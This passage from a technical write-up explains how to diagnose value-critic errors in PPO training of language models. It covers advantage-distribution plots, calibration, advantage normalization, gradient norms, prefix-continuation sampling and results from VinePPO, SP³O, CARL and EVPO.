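The table lists plots of the raw difference $G-V$ over unmasked tokens, the critic fault each pattern suggests, and other explanations to rule out.

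| Pattern | Critic fault it suggests | What else could cause it |
|---|---|---|
| Mean stays above zero | Predictions too low, often because the policy has improved | A filter that removes truncated responses |
| Mean stays below zero | Predictions too high, perhaps after the policy got worse | A failing grader that returns zeros |
| Standard deviation exceeds that of the returns | Predictions add more variance than they remove | Nearly identical returns, so that even small errors dominate |
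| Tails beyond the largest possible advantage | Predictions outside the reward range | With learned rewards, extreme scores or KL penalties |
| Negative advantages larger than positive ones | Predictions too high | A success rate above 50% |
| Early tokens have the most positive averages | Unfinished responses undervalued, as with a critic copied from a reward model | Too few long responses to measure the later positions |
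| Long responses have negative averages | Predictions that stay flat as a response drags on | Failures that run longer than successes |
| Easy prompts positive, hard prompts negative | Predictions too similar across prompts | Sorting prompts by the same rewards that enter the advantages |

The filter in the first row can make even a perfect critic look inaccurate. In the earlier example, where the policy finishes 80% of its attempts, the mean advantage on the filtered data would be +0.15 even with a perfect critic.

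Sampling noise can hide a small offset in the mean of a single batch. With 512 pass/fail responses and a standard deviation of 0.5, the standard error of the mean is about 0.02, however many tokens the responses contain. An offset of 0.2 is obvious in one batch, but an offset of 0.02 is visible only after averaging over many.

The clearest test is to check the largest and smallest advantages. With rewards of 0 and 1 and $\lambda=1$, an advantage above 1 requires a negative prediction from the critic, and one below −1 requires a prediction above 1. Unbounded learned scores have no such limit, so a developer has to look at the predictions and the returns separately.

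### Position, length and difficulty

The true value of a prefix $s$ is defined as the average return from it, so $\mathbb{E}[G-V^\pi(s)\mid s]=0$. An accurate critic's advantages therefore average zero over any group of tokens selected using only information in the prefix, such as the prompt or the number of tokens so far. They may not average zero over groups selected using what happens later, such as the final length or the outcome.

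Suppose half of all responses succeed after 1,000 tokens and the rest fail after 2,000, and nothing in the first 1,000 tokens indicates which will happen. The true value is 0.5 for the first 1,000 tokens and 0 after that. The table compares an accurate critic with a flat one that predicts 0.5 throughout.

| Group of tokens | Accurate critic | Flat critic |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens 1 to 1,000 | 0 | 0 |
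| Tokens 1,001 to 2,000 | 0 | −0.5 |
| All tokens of short responses | +0.5 | +0.5 |
| All tokens of long responses | −0.25 | −0.5 |

The plot by final length slopes downward for both critics, so the slope alone doesn't show a fault. The plot by position distinguishes them if position is counted in tokens from the start. If position is instead a fraction of the finished response, the accurate critic's average is 0 in the first half and +0.25 in the second, with each response weighted equally. This rise appears only because the tokens are aligned by final length, which the critic could not have known.

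Truncation makes the length plot even harder to interpret. Responses cut off at the length limit all appear at the right edge, usually with negative advantages because they get little or no reward.

The spread of the advantages also depends on position, and it normally shrinks as a response goes on because less is left to chance. The critic's task may get easier too. Venkatraman and colleagues, who trained a model to fill in Sudoku grids one cell at a time, point out that the critic has to account for many possible completions early in a puzzle but only has to check an almost full grid near the end. The advantages should therefore vary widely at early positions, but their average should still be close to zero.

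A flat critic can pass the position test when all responses have the same length. The average true value across responses is then the same at every position, so a constant prediction at that level gives a mean of zero everywhere, even if the true values rise in some responses and fall in others. Detecting the critic's error requires estimates of the true value within individual responses.

A plot of advantage against prompt difficulty can show critic errors that don't exist if it sorts prompts by the same rewards used to compute the advantages. Suppose every prompt has a 50% success rate and the critic correctly predicts 0.5. By luck, some groups of eight responses will contain six successes. Their average advantage is +0.25, so they look like easy prompts that the critic underrates. Sorting each response by the success rate of the other responses to its prompt avoids this, because chance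 affects each response's reward independently.

That success rate is still a rough measure of difficulty. Venkatraman and colleagues calculate that at a 50% success rate its standard error is 0.19 in groups of eight and 0.13 in groups of 16. Success rates from a separate evaluation of the same policy would be better, if available.

A sound plot of advantage against prompt difficulty can reveal errors that cancel in the batch mean. If half the prompts have a 90% success rate and half have a 10% success rate, a critic that always predicts 0.5 has a mean advantage of zero, but the mean is +0.4 on the easy prompts and −0.4 on the hard ones. A wide spread of advantages on some prompts does not by itself indicate a critic error, because return noise differs between prompts.

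### Measured asymmetry and calibration

*Start Classifying* compares the raw advantages from a squared-error critic and an HL-Gauss critic, which trains by classification. It reports the average advantages on AIME 2024 over the course of training, with 64 rollouts per problem, pass/fail rewards and $\lambda=1$.

| Step | Squared error: correct / wrong | Ratio | HL-Gauss: correct / wrong | Ratio |
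|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | +0.777 / −0.104 | 0.13 | +0.670 / −0.226 | 0.34 |
| 90 | +0.512 / −0.404 | 0.79 | +0.527 / −0.360 | 0.68 |
| 150 | +0.312 / −0.538 | 1.72 | +0.472 / −0.403 | 0.85 |
| 300 | +0.227 / −0.597 | 2.63 | +0.458 / −0.466 | 1.02 |

The ratio is the average size of the negative advantages divided by that of the positive ones. *Start Classifying* considers the learning signal balanced when the ratio is near 1. By step 300, training with the squared-error critic penalized wrong responses 2.6 times as strongly as it rewarded correct ones.

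A ratio of 1 is right only at a 50% success rate, however. If a fraction $p$ of the rollouts succeed and the critic has no average error, the advantages average zero, so

$$p\,\bar A_{\text{correct}}=(1-p)\,\big|\bar A_{\text{wrong}}\big|,\qquad \frac{|\bar A_{\text{wrong}}|}{\bar A_{\text{correct}}}=\frac{p}{1-p}.$$

At a 90% success rate, an accurate critic has a ratio of 9. The starting model solved 10.7% of its AIME 2024 attempts, so a low ratio at step 30 is unsurprising, and some of the later rise comes from the policy improving.

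The final ratio of 2.63 points to a critic error. An unbiased critic would produce this ratio at a success rate of 72%. The policy trained with this critic succeeded in 34.3% of its attempts and solved 63.3% of the problems at least once, so its success rate on the problems it could solve was about 54%. If half the rollouts in the test were correct, the mean advantage was about −0.185, which means the critic's predictions were too high by about 0.185 on average.

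Batch normalization removes this asymmetry from the averages in the table, although *Start Classifying* argues that it doesn't. Once the batch mean is zero, the formula above applies to any critic, so the ratio depends only on the success rate. With equal numbers of correct and wrong rollouts, subtracting the mean would give ±0.41 for squared error and ±0.46 for HL-Gauss. Normalization can't remove error that varies from prefix to prefix.

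The paper's calibration test measures errors of that kind. It used 7,680 prefixes, taken at four positions in each AIME 2024 rollout, and estimated each prefix's true value from 256 continuations. It then compared the critics on three scores.

- The Brier score is the mean squared error of a predicted probability. HL-Gauss lowered it by 19.4%.
- Expected calibration error sorts the predictions into bins, measures the gap between the average prediction and the success rate in each, and averages the gaps, weighted by bin size. HL-Gauss lowered it by 18.4%.
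- Maximum calibration error is the largest of those gaps. It fell from 0.42 to 0.30.

The Brier scores differed most on prefixes with a true value above 0 but below 0.5, where the squared-error critic scored 0.296 and the HL-Gauss critic 0.121. The squared-error critic overestimated the value where success was unlikely and underestimated it where success was likely. If the true value is 0.1 and the critic predicts 0.5, a rare success gets an advantage of +0.5 instead of +0.9, and each failure gets −0.5 instead of −0.1.

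A critic can be well calibrated without being able to tell good prefixes from bad ones. A critic that always predicts the average success rate has no calibration error, but its EV is 0. The table suggests that the squared-error critic separated outcomes better than the HL-Gauss critic. At step 300, the squared-error critic's predictions averaged 0.77 on correct rollouts and 0.60 on wrong ones, while the HL-Gauss critic's averaged 0.54 and 0.47. The gaps, computed before rounding, were 0.18 and 0.08. If both critics scored similar rollouts, the HL-Gauss critic was better calibrated but separated outcomes less well, so calibration error and EV should be reported together.

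Calibration scores need outcomes that are either 0 or 1. For a learned reward model, the equivalent check is to group tokens into bins by predicted value and compare the average prediction with the average return in each bin.

### Whether to normalize the advantages

Dividing by the standard deviation enlarges the advantages when a policy has almost nothing left to learn. The next table assumes an accurate critic and the same success rate on every prompt.

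| Success rate | Raw: success / failure | Standard deviation | Normalized: success / failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | +0.50 / −0.50 | 0.50 | +1.0 / −1.0 |
| 90% | +0.10 / −0.90 | 0.30 | +0.3 / −3.0 |
| 99% | +0.01 / −0.99 | 0.10 | +0.1 / −9.9 |

As the success rate approaches 100%, the raw advantages of most tokens shrink toward zero, so without normalization the policy changes little. Normalization keeps the standard deviation of the advantages at 1, so the rare failures get very large advantages and a single one can dominate a batch. If every response in a batch succeeds, the only variation left is critic error, and normalization scales it up to that same standard deviation.

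Qi and colleagues observed this on their 1,460 solvable math problems. With normalization, the range of the advantages grew as the policy neared a perfect score, while the raw advantages stayed small and stable. Training reward was about the same in both runs, but accuracy on AIME 2025 held up better without normalization. On 40,300 problems, the advantages grew less and removing normalization helped only modestly, probably because the policy was still far from solving all of them. Qi and colleagues recommend leaving normalization out by default.

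They also object to subtracting the mean because it can reverse signs. If a lagging critic raises the batch's mean advantage to +0.2, subtracting that mean changes the advantage of a correct response from +0.1 to −0.1 on a prompt where the critic accurately predicted 0.9. PPO then makes that response's tokens less likely.

There is still a reasonable case for normalization. It removes the uniform part of a lagging critic's error and keeps the size of the advantages stable when the reward's scale is arbitrary, as it is with a learned reward model. It also limits the damage from an untrained critic, whose raw advantages may be several times too large. Pan credits normalization over the whole batch with stabilizing *REINFORCE++*, which has no critic. Normalization also enlarges the advantages of rare successes, as it does those of rare failures, and this may speed up learning on hard problems.

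Adam also weakens the argument that raw advantages let the updates fade out. If the advantages shrink slowly over hundreds of steps, Adam's rescaling offsets much of the resulting drop in update size. Raw advantages mainly affect how much one batch counts relative to nearby batches.

On balance, raw advantages suit a warmed-up critic and a reward with a known range, especially late in training. Normalization is safer with a learned reward or a new critic. Dividing by a fixed estimate of the reward's standard deviation is a compromise that sets the scale without enlarging the small advantages late in training.

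### Gradient norms and clip fractions

The policy gradient multiplies each token's score gradient by its advantage, so errors in the advantages carry over to the gradient. If a batch contains $B$ independent responses with gradient contributions $g_i$, and $\hat g$ is their average, then

$$\mathbb{E}\|\hat g\|^2=\underbrace{\big\|\mathbb{E}[g_i]\big\|^2}_{\text{signal}}+\underbrace{\tfrac1B\,\mathrm{tr}\,\mathrm{Cov}(g_i)}_{\text{noise}} .$$

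At $\lambda=1$, a bad critic increases the noise but leaves the signal unchanged. With an EV of −33.6, the noise term would be roughly 35 times as large as with a constant baseline. If noise dominates, the gradient norm would be about six times as large. Gradient clipping then shrinks the signal along with the noise.

Pan trained a 3-billion-parameter model on Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, and recorded the policy's gradient norm before clipping. The norm was clearly elevated during roughly the first 150 steps, while EV was near or below zero. The timing fits the formula, but the policy also differs in other ways early in training. Li and colleagues found a similar association on math problems. Training the critic on only a few positions per response gave more accurate values and, for most of the run, smaller and steadier policy updates.

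The critic can be inaccurate even when the gradient norm looks normal. Normalization holds the overall size of the advantages constant, so a noisier critic may shrink the useful part of the gradient while barely changing the norm. A high norm can come from critic errors, but also from stale rollouts or a few extreme rewards.

A more direct test is to compute the gradient twice on the same batch, with the same policy weights and no normalization. The first computation uses the critic's advantages at $\lambda=1$, and the second uses each return minus the batch's average return. If the gradient from the critic's advantages has the larger norm on most batches, the critic is probably adding noise.

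The policy's clip fraction, the share of tokens for which clipping removes the gradient, responds less directly to critic errors. When a run takes several steps on a batch, each step reuses the same advantages, so PPO keeps raising the probability of a token with a wrongly positive advantage until clipping removes its gradient. Critic noise can therefore raise the clip fraction, but so can a higher learning rate or more passes over the data. If the run takes only one step per batch and the sampler and learner compute the same probabilities, the clip fraction stays at zero however bad the critic is.

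## Checking value estimates within a response

Plots of average advantages can't show whether a critic detects the step at which a particular response goes wrong. Wang and colleagues give an example from a math problem in which the policy correctly derived that $\sin^2 x=0$ and then wrongly claimed that $x=0$ was the only solution. The share of the policy's continuations that reached the right answer fell by 0.992 after this claim, from nearly all to almost none, but the critic's prediction rose by 0.036.

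A critic can make this kind of error in every response and still have a good explained variance (EV), because much of the variation in returns comes from differences between easy and hard prompts. Sampling new continuations from the middle of a response tests for the error directly. The measurements below all come from tasks with automatically checked answers, but the test also works with a learned reward model.

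### How a flat critic gets a good EV

Suppose, as before, that the policy solves half the prompts 90% of the time and the other half 10% of the time. Every response has 1,000 tokens, and token 500 fully determines whether it succeeds. Up to that token, two critics both predict 0.9 on easy prompts and 0.1 on hard ones. The accurate critic then predicts 1 if the response will succeed and 0 if it will fail, while the flat critic repeats its first prediction to the end.

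The returns have a variance of 0.25. The flat critic's errors have a variance of 0.09 at every token, which gives an EV of 0.64. The accurate critic's error variance is 0.09 in the first half and zero in the second, for an average of 0.045 and an EV of 0.82. The next table shows a failed response to an easy prompt.

| | Accurate critic | Flat critic |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction before and after token 500 | 0.9, then 0 | 0.9 throughout |
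| Advantage of the wrong step, $\lambda=1$ | −0.9 | −0.9 |
| Advantage of the wrong step, $\lambda=0.95$ | −0.9 | About 0 |
| Advantage of each later token, $\lambda=1$ | 0 | −0.9 |

At $\lambda=1$, both critics give the wrong step the correct advantage, but the flat critic also penalizes the 500 tokens after it, which didn't affect the outcome. This baseline error adds noise but no bias. At $\lambda=0.95$, the flat critic gives the policy practically no signal to avoid the wrong step, because the final reward is too far away to have much effect on that step's advantage.

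In this example, 0.64 is also the highest EV any critic can reach at the prompt, so a developer who compared the flat critic's EV with that maximum would conclude that the critic was perfect.

### Sampling continuations from a prefix

The test has four steps.

1. Load the policy and critic from the same checkpoint, and let the policy respond to a set of prompts, preferably held out from training.
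2. Choose several prefixes in each response, for example at regular intervals or at the ends of reasoning steps.
3. From each prefix, sample $K$ new continuations with the same temperature and length limit as in training.
4. Average the returns of the continuations and compare the result with the critic's prediction at that prefix.

For a pass/fail reward with success probability $p$, the standard error of the average is $\sqrt{p(1-p)/K}$, which is largest at $p=0.5$. The standard error of a change between two prefixes is larger by a factor of $\sqrt2$, because both averages are noisy.

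| Continuations per prefix | Standard error of one value at $p=0.5$ | Standard error of a change |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.125 | 0.177 |
| 64 | 0.063 | 0.088 |
| 256 | 0.031 | 0.044 |

Sixteen continuations are enough to detect a fall from 0.9 to 0, but a fall from 0.6 to 0.4 is about one standard error of the difference. With 64 continuations, it is more than two. For a learned reward, the standard error of each estimate is the standard deviation of the $K$ continuations' returns divided by $\sqrt K$. If that standard deviation is 1, the standard error is 0.25 with 16 continuations and 0.125 with 64. The returns must include the remaining KL penalty if the critic's target does.

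Sampling noise also makes the critic look worse than it is. At $p=0.5$, even a perfect critic would appear to have a mean squared error of 0.016 with 16 continuations. Subtracting $\hat p(1-\hat p)/(K-1)$ at each prefix, where $\hat p$ is the measured success rate, removes this excess on average. A developer can therefore estimate the critic's overall error with few continuations per prefix and use the remaining compute to sample more responses. Evaluating an individual step still requires many continuations. If a developer searches hundreds of prefixes for the largest drop, chance has probably exaggerated the one they find, so they should measure it again with fresh continuations.

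This check can take a great deal of compute. Wang and colleagues tested nine prefixes in each of 512 responses, with 128 continuations per prefix, or about 590,000 continuations for one policy at one checkpoint. That equals the number of responses in 1,152 of their training batches, although continuations are shorter than full responses. A routine check can be much smaller, such as 50 responses with five prefixes each and 16 continuations per prefix, for a total of 4,000 continuations. If these average half the length of a response, generating them takes about as much compute as generating four batches of 512 responses. Running the check every 200 batches would add about 2% to the compute used for generation.

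### VinePPO's measurements

In *VinePPO*, Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024) applied this test to PPO's critic with 256 continuations at each reasoning step. The policy was a 7-billion-parameter model being trained on competition math with a pass/fail reward. Across their tasks, the critic's EV was between 0.7 and 0.9, which they took as a sign that it was well trained.

The sampled values, however, showed that the critic often rated hopeless steps as promising and vice versa. The share of its predictions within 0.05 of the sampled value started low and reached only about 65%. Kazemnejad and colleagues also sampled five possible next steps from the same point and checked whether the critic gave the best one the highest value. For most of training, it did so about 20% of the time, the rate expected by chance.

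The critic's error grew as the response went on, even though the outcome is less uncertain near the end. Kazemnejad and colleagues suspect that the critic memorized the early steps, which resemble its training data, and failed to generalize to the more varied later ones. The policy answered each training problem 64 times over the run, so the critic had many chances to memorize.

VinePPO replaces the critic with the average of nine continuations from each step. This average is unbiased but noisy, with a standard error of 0.17 at a success rate of 0.5. It identified the best of the five steps with high accuracy, so the critic's failure was not simply due to the steps being equally good. With all other settings unchanged, VinePPO outperformed PPO on both math datasets and with both model sizes. Each iteration took up to five times as long as PPO's with a 1.1-billion-parameter model and twice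 as long with the larger one, but VinePPO reached PPO's best accuracy in a third of the time with the smaller model and two thirds with the larger. The extra sampling takes more compute as responses get longer, because there are more steps to evaluate and each continuation is longer.

### Other tests of PPO critics

A group baseline also stays constant within a response, so it is a natural standard for comparing a critic's accuracy. In *Hista and Numca*, Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026) froze a 1.5-billion-parameter policy and trained a critic on its responses to math problems. They then compared the critic's predictions at about 5,000 prefixes with the average reward of 20 continuations from each prefix. The average reward of 40 responses to the same prompt, used as a prediction, had a mean absolute error of 0.164. At $\lambda=1$, the critic's error was 0.161 on new data and 0.152 on data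 it had trained on. Its predictions were nearly identical to the group averages.

These gaps matter more than they seem to, because even a perfect critic would show some error. With 20 continuations and a success rate of 0.5, sampling noise alone gives a mean absolute error of about 0.09. The critic still missed usable information, since Chen and colleagues got an error of 0.136 with a simple rule that averages the rewards of responses containing the same intermediate numbers.

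Wang and colleagues measured how often the critic's prediction moved in the same direction as the sampled value between neighboring prefixes. During PPO training of an 8-billion-parameter model, this share fell from 50.3% to 45.9%, where a coin flip would give 50%. Even a perfect critic would score well below 100%, because sampling noise moves the sampled value in a random direction when the true value stays the same. But in a separate test with a frozen policy, an ordinary critic scored only 51.2% even on changes larger than one standard error.

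*Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a similar pattern in individual responses. The critic's value didn't fall at the error that later led to a contradiction. It rose when the response verified a conclusion, but not at the earlier steps that led to it. Without sampled continuations, it is hard to tell whether the critic was wrong. If the policy usually corrects its own mistakes, an error may barely change its chance of success, and the value should stay high.

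Li, Li and colleagues (2026) report more encouraging evidence in *Unlocking the Critic*. They trained a critic on math problems for 800 steps, during which its EV rose from −32 to about 0.55. They measured its ranking ability by AUC, the probability that the critic gives a randomly chosen success a higher value than a randomly chosen failure (0.5 is chance). With only the first 256 tokens visible, AUC was already 0.958, largely because the critic recognized which problems were hard. Among attempts at the same problem, AUC started near chance and rose to 0.84 with 4,096 tokens visible, so the critic had also learned to tell good attempts from bad ones.

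Across nine checkpoints, this within-problem AUC correlated with EV at 0.91. But all nine came from one run, and both measures tend to rise as a critic trains. Ranking attempts is also easier than locating an error. A critic whose value estimate drops 2,000 tokens after a mistake can still rank the finished attempts correctly.

### Value flattening

In *Rethinking Critic Learning in PPO*, Li and colleagues call the mismatch "value flattening." They trained a 4-billion-parameter model on math problems with a verifier and $\lambda=1$. They compared the critic's estimates with sampled values at 19 points in each of 64 responses, using 128 to 256 continuations per point.

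The sampled values often changed sharply between neighboring points, while the critic's predictions barely moved and sometimes moved in the wrong direction. This happened in correct and incorrect responses and at every stage of training. Li and colleagues selected the individual responses they plot for their large changes, so these examples overstate the typical mismatch. A separate plot of changes between neighboring points shows the same pattern, with the critic's changes concentrated near zero. As training went on, the critic became better at separating successful responses from failed ones. A metric that compares whole responses would have shown this improvement but missed that a smaller share of the variation in the critic's predictions was within responses.

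Li and colleagues offer two explanations. The first comes from the loss. With $\lambda=1$ and a single final reward $R$, every token in a response has the same target. Let $v_t$ be the prediction at token $t$ and $\bar v$ the average prediction over the response. Writing $v_t-R$ as $(v_t-\bar v)+(\bar v-R)$ and squaring gives

$$\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}(v_t-R)^2=(\bar v-R)^2+\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}(v_t-\bar v)^2 .$$

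The cross term vanishes because the deviations from $\bar v$ sum to zero. The last term is the variance of the predictions within the response, so the loss penalizes any change in the predicted value. In the failed response from the earlier table, the accurate critic predicts 0.9 for the first half and 0 for the second. Its loss on this response is 0.405, half of which is the variance term, so a constant prediction of 0.45 would have half the loss.

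The second explanation is that neighboring tokens produce nearly the same update. Two adjacent prefixes differ by one token, so the critic's internal representations of them are very similar. A linear output layer's gradient is proportional to the prediction error times the representation, so errors of the same sign give gradients that point in almost the same direction. Li and colleagues measured high similarity throughout training, and it decreased with the distance between tokens. Thousands of tokens thus provide far fewer distinct training signals, and an update that raises one prediction also raises those around it, which makes a sharp change between neighboring predictions hard to learn.

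To see whether flattening occurs outside language models, Li and colleagues trained a critic on FrozenLake, a grid maze in which an agent must reach a goal without falling into a hole. They compared the critic's predictions with the true value of each square. As they enlarged the maze without changing the training settings, the predicted values became smoother across the maze and less accurate. They conclude that flattening gets worse as the number of possible states grows. But with fixed settings, a larger maze also means less training data for each square, so part of the effect could be ordinary undertraining.

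### Whether the penalty explains the flattening

The variance term can't cause flattening by itself, because the true value still minimizes the expected squared error at every prefix. The decomposition above only rearranges that loss, so it has the same optimum.

The next table shows how for the easy prompts in the example, averaging both terms over the 90% of responses that succeed and the 10% that fail.

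| Critic | Error of the average prediction | Variance within responses | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 0.0225 | 0.0225 | 0.045 |
| Flat at 0.9 | 0.09 | 0 | 0.09 |

The accurate critic has a variance penalty, but its average prediction is much closer to the outcome because its predictions rise in responses that succeed and fall in those that fail. The constant prediction of 0.45 that suited the failed response would do badly on the successful responses, which outnumber failures nine to one.

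Flattening must therefore come from how a real critic learns from limited data. Beyond the first few tokens, almost every prefix appears only once in training, with a single outcome. A critic that memorized each response's reward and predicted it at every token would have zero training loss and completely flat predictions. The similar gradients make sharp changes slow to learn, and the policy keeps changing in the meantime. Under these conditions, the variance term may well favor flat predictions. Li and colleagues reasonably describe it as one contributing factor.

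Wang and colleagues' experiments also suggest that the difficulty is in learning the values, because they improved the critic without changing what it should ultimately predict. Their critic outputs a change in the log-odds of success at each token, adds up the changes so far and converts the sum to a probability with a sigmoid. This idea comes from Bayes' rule. With a pass/fail reward, a token changes the log-odds by the log of how much more likely it is in successful continuations than in failed ones. With a frozen policy, replacing squared error with cross-entropy in an ordinary critic left directional accuracy at 51%, while adding up changes raised it to 54%. The improvement was larger in full training runs, and average math scores rose by 7.0 and 8.4 points over PPO for models with 4 and 8 billion parameters.

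### Training the critic at three positions

Li and colleagues' remedy, SP³O, computes the value loss at only a few widely spaced tokens. It uses the tokens at 30%, 60% and 90% of each response, and adds one at 95% for responses of at least 6,144 tokens. The critic still predicts a value at every token, and the policy update is unchanged.

Compared with PPO's critic, this lowered the squared error in how the value changes within a response by 36% at the 30% mark, 11% at the 60% mark and 21% at the 90% mark. The critic trained at these positions, so the improvement could be smaller elsewhere. Over training, the critic became better at separating responses and kept more variation within them.

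The policies improved too. The table gives average accuracy on seven math benchmarks and six tests of general reasoning.

| Model and tests | PPO | GRPO | SP³O |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion parameters, math | 37.6 | 39.3 | 45.6 |
| 4 billion parameters, general | 52.0 | 56.4 | 59.3 |
| 8 billion parameters, math | 48.5 | 47.9 | 50.5 |
| 8 billion parameters, general | 64.4 | 64.9 | 66.4 |

The gain on math was 8 points for the smaller model but only 2 for the larger. Such comparisons depend heavily on the baseline. On the same seven benchmarks, Wang and colleagues' run with an improved critic scored 45.9, and Li and colleagues' ordinary PPO run with an 8-billion-parameter model scored higher, though the two runs used different training data.

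Three to eight positions worked better than 16 or 64, although results varied noticeably between runs. Placement mattered more than the number of positions. With three positions chosen at random, the smaller model scored 36.6 on math, slightly below PPO. This result is hard to reconcile with either explanation of flattening. Three random tokens out of thousands are rarely neighbors, so they avoid most of the redundant updates. Their average loss is also an unbiased estimate of the response's full loss, so in expectation it has the same optimum and the same pressure toward flat predictions. The fixed positions must therefore help in some way that the experiments don't fully identify. Covering the end of the response explains part of the benefit, since removing the extra position at 95% lowered the math score from 45.6 to 44.1 and raised the rate of repetitive output from 1% to 18%.

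Fixed fractions also have a drawback, because a token's fractional position depends on the response's final length. In the earlier example, successes end after 1,000 tokens and failures run to 2,000, so token 300 is at the 30% mark only in the successes. The critic therefore trains on that token only with returns of 1 and learns a value of 1 instead of 0.5. Real lengths vary more smoothly, which reduces the bias, but it could still be substantial where failures run long. Choosing positions by the number of tokens so far would avoid this bias.

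### Credit from the difference between two predictions

Tool use gives a critic more natural places to make its predictions. In CARL, the method that Kumar and colleagues introduce in *Knowing When to Ask*, the policy writes a query or some code, extracts the useful part of the tool's output, and eventually gives an answer. The critic predicts the chance of success at each boundary $s_k$ between these segments. A segment's advantage is the change in that prediction,

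$$A_k=V_\phi(s_{k+1})-V_\phi(s_k),$$

and the last segment's advantage is the reward minus the final prediction. In one example, a search found a film director's birth year, but the policy left the year out of its summary. The search got an advantage of +0.28 and the summary −0.22.

A flat critic would be useless here, because every segment except the last would get an advantage of zero. Kumar and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model, whose held-out EV reached 0.79, and a 3-billion-parameter model, whose EV rose from 0.48 to 0.76. They argue that a high EV makes the differences reliable, but even a flat critic can have a high EV. A high EV is also not always necessary, because if the critic predicts 0.2 too much at both ends of a segment, the errors cancel and the advantage is correct.

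They also report how well the critic ranks questions before the policy has written anything. The critic separated questions that the base model could sometimes answer without tools from those the base model always got wrong, with an AUC of 0.93 for the larger model and 0.85 for the smaller. The expected calibration errors were 0.043 and 0.059, respectively. Without warmup, the larger model's critic had an AUC of 0.54 and a calibration error of 0.238. The results with warmup are good, but they concern only the first prediction, so a critic that kept the same estimate throughout each response could match them.

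The more relevant test covers 300 summaries of tool output from the larger model. An annotator recorded whether the tool had found the needed fact and whether the summary kept it.

| What happened | Cases | Expected change in value | Share with that change |
|---|---|---|---|
| The summary kept the fact | 175 | Rise | 79.4% |
| The summary lost the fact | 86 | Fall | 72.1% |

In the other 39 cases, the tool had not found the fact. These rates are far better than the near-chance results on math, but the tests differ. Kumar and colleagues compared the critic with a person's judgment of whether a fact was present, while Wang and colleagues compared it with sampled success rates. The two measures can disagree because a policy that already knew the fact could drop it from the summary and still answer correctly.

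The task is also easier for a critic because an episode typically has between three and seven boundaries, and the context changes a lot at each one. CARL trains the critic only at those boundaries, so its supervision is also sparse, but the positions don't depend on the final length.

An ablation with three runs per setting supports using these differences. With the smaller model, the average score on five benchmarks was 48.0 when each segment's advantage was the change in value. It fell to 40.9 at $\lambda=1$, where each segment's advantage is the final reward minus the value predicted at its start. Moving the segment boundaries to random tokens lowered the score to 42.2, although this also removed the separate credit for queries and summaries.

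## Whether critic metrics predict policy performance

Developers usually watch explained variance (EV) during a run to find out whether the policy is learning or about to fail. This use assumes that a poor critic harms learning, that critic metrics get worse before the policy does, and that improving the metrics improves the policy. Experiments support the first claim, at least for very poor critics. The evidence that better metrics lead to better policies is mixed, and no published study appears to have tested critic metrics as an early warning. All the results below come from automatically scored tasks.

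### Why an EV of zero is a boundary

Pan's *EVPO* contains the most direct argument for using EV to judge a critic. It assumes $\gamma=\lambda=1$ and a reward only at the end, so the advantage is the return minus a baseline. The baseline is either the critic's prediction or a constant, the average return.

Let $P_c$ be the variance of the critic's errors, $P_0$ the variance of the true values and $\sigma^2$ the average return noise. By the same split as before, the advantages have variance $\sigma^2+P_c$ with the critic and $\sigma^2+P_0$ with the constant, so

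$$\mathrm{EV}=1-\frac{\sigma^2+P_c}{\sigma^2+P_0}=\frac{P_0-P_c}{P_0+\sigma^2}.$$

The denominator is positive, so the sign of EV depends only on whether the critic's errors vary more than the true values do. When EV is zero, the two baselines leave the same variance. Return noise moves EV closer to zero but can't change its sign.

The derivation assumes that the critic's errors are uncorrelated with the return noise, so it holds only for rollouts the critic hasn't trained on.

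Pan presents the result through the Kalman filter, a method for combining two noisy estimates. The ideal blend would give the constant a weight of $K=P_c/(P_c+P_0)$ and the critic the rest. $K$ equals $\tfrac12$ exactly when EV is zero. Nobody can calculate $K$ during training, because it depends on the unknown true values, so *EVPO* uses only the sign of EV to choose between the two baselines.

The blend also assumes that the two baselines' errors are uncorrelated, which is often false. In the earlier example with success rates of 90% and 10%, a critic whose predictions are too close to the mean, at 0.7 and 0.3, has $P_c=0.04$ and $P_0=0.16$, so $K=0.2$. The blend predicts 0.66 and 0.34, which is worse than the critic alone. Choosing a baseline by the sign of EV doesn't require this assumption.

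### Where the sign of EV can mislead

The theorem compares the critic with one average for the whole batch, but a group baseline uses a separate average for each prompt. The timid critic has an EV of 0.48, well above zero. The next table compares this critic with other baselines at the prompt.

| Baseline | Variance of the advantages |
|---|---|
| Average over all prompts | 0.250 |
| Timid critic | 0.130 |
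| Average of the prompt's 3 other responses | 0.120 |
| Average of the prompt's 7 other responses | 0.103 |
| True value | 0.090 |

With four or more responses per prompt, GRPO's group baseline leaves less variance than this critic, so a positive explained variance over mixed prompts doesn't show that PPO's baseline is better.

Pan's pseudocode avoids this problem by calculating EV within each prompt's group of responses, although the EV curve for the Sokoban experiment pools all 128 rollouts in a batch. In small groups, however, the sign of EV is very noisy. For example, if half the responses in a batch have a true value of 0.6 and half have 0.4, and the critic predicts both exactly, its EV is 0.04. The measured EV is zero or negative about 41% of the time in a group of eight responses, about 13% with 128 responses, and about 1% with 512. EV is also undefined when all the returns in a group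 are identical, which happens in 43% of groups of eight at a 90% success rate.

*EVPO* also chooses the baseline using the same returns it is then subtracted from. The baseline therefore depends on the sampled tokens, so the argument that subtracting it leaves the average gradient unchanged no longer holds exactly. Choosing the baseline using the explained variance of earlier batches would avoid this.

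EV also ignores constant errors, which raise the mean squared advantage and so add noise to the policy gradient unless training subtracts the batch mean from the advantages. In the 90%/10% example, a critic that is perfect except for predicting 1 too much everywhere still has an EV of 0.64, but its mean squared advantage is 1.09, compared with 0.25 when the average return is used as the baseline.

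When $\lambda<1$, the quality of the policy gradient depends on bias as well as variance. Wei and colleagues compared policy gradients in a simulated running task with a reference gradient computed from about two million trajectories. PPO's gradients had less relative noise than GRPO's in 66 of 90 comparisons, but their average direction was less accurate in all 90. Which method is better therefore depends on the batch size, and EV contains no information about which one that is.

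### Making the critic worse or better on purpose

In Pan's Sokoban run, EV and the success rate were both low for roughly the first 150 steps, and the success rate was unstable. This overlap does not show that low EV caused the poor performance, because a policy that rarely succeeds produces returns with little variance, which lowers EV by itself.

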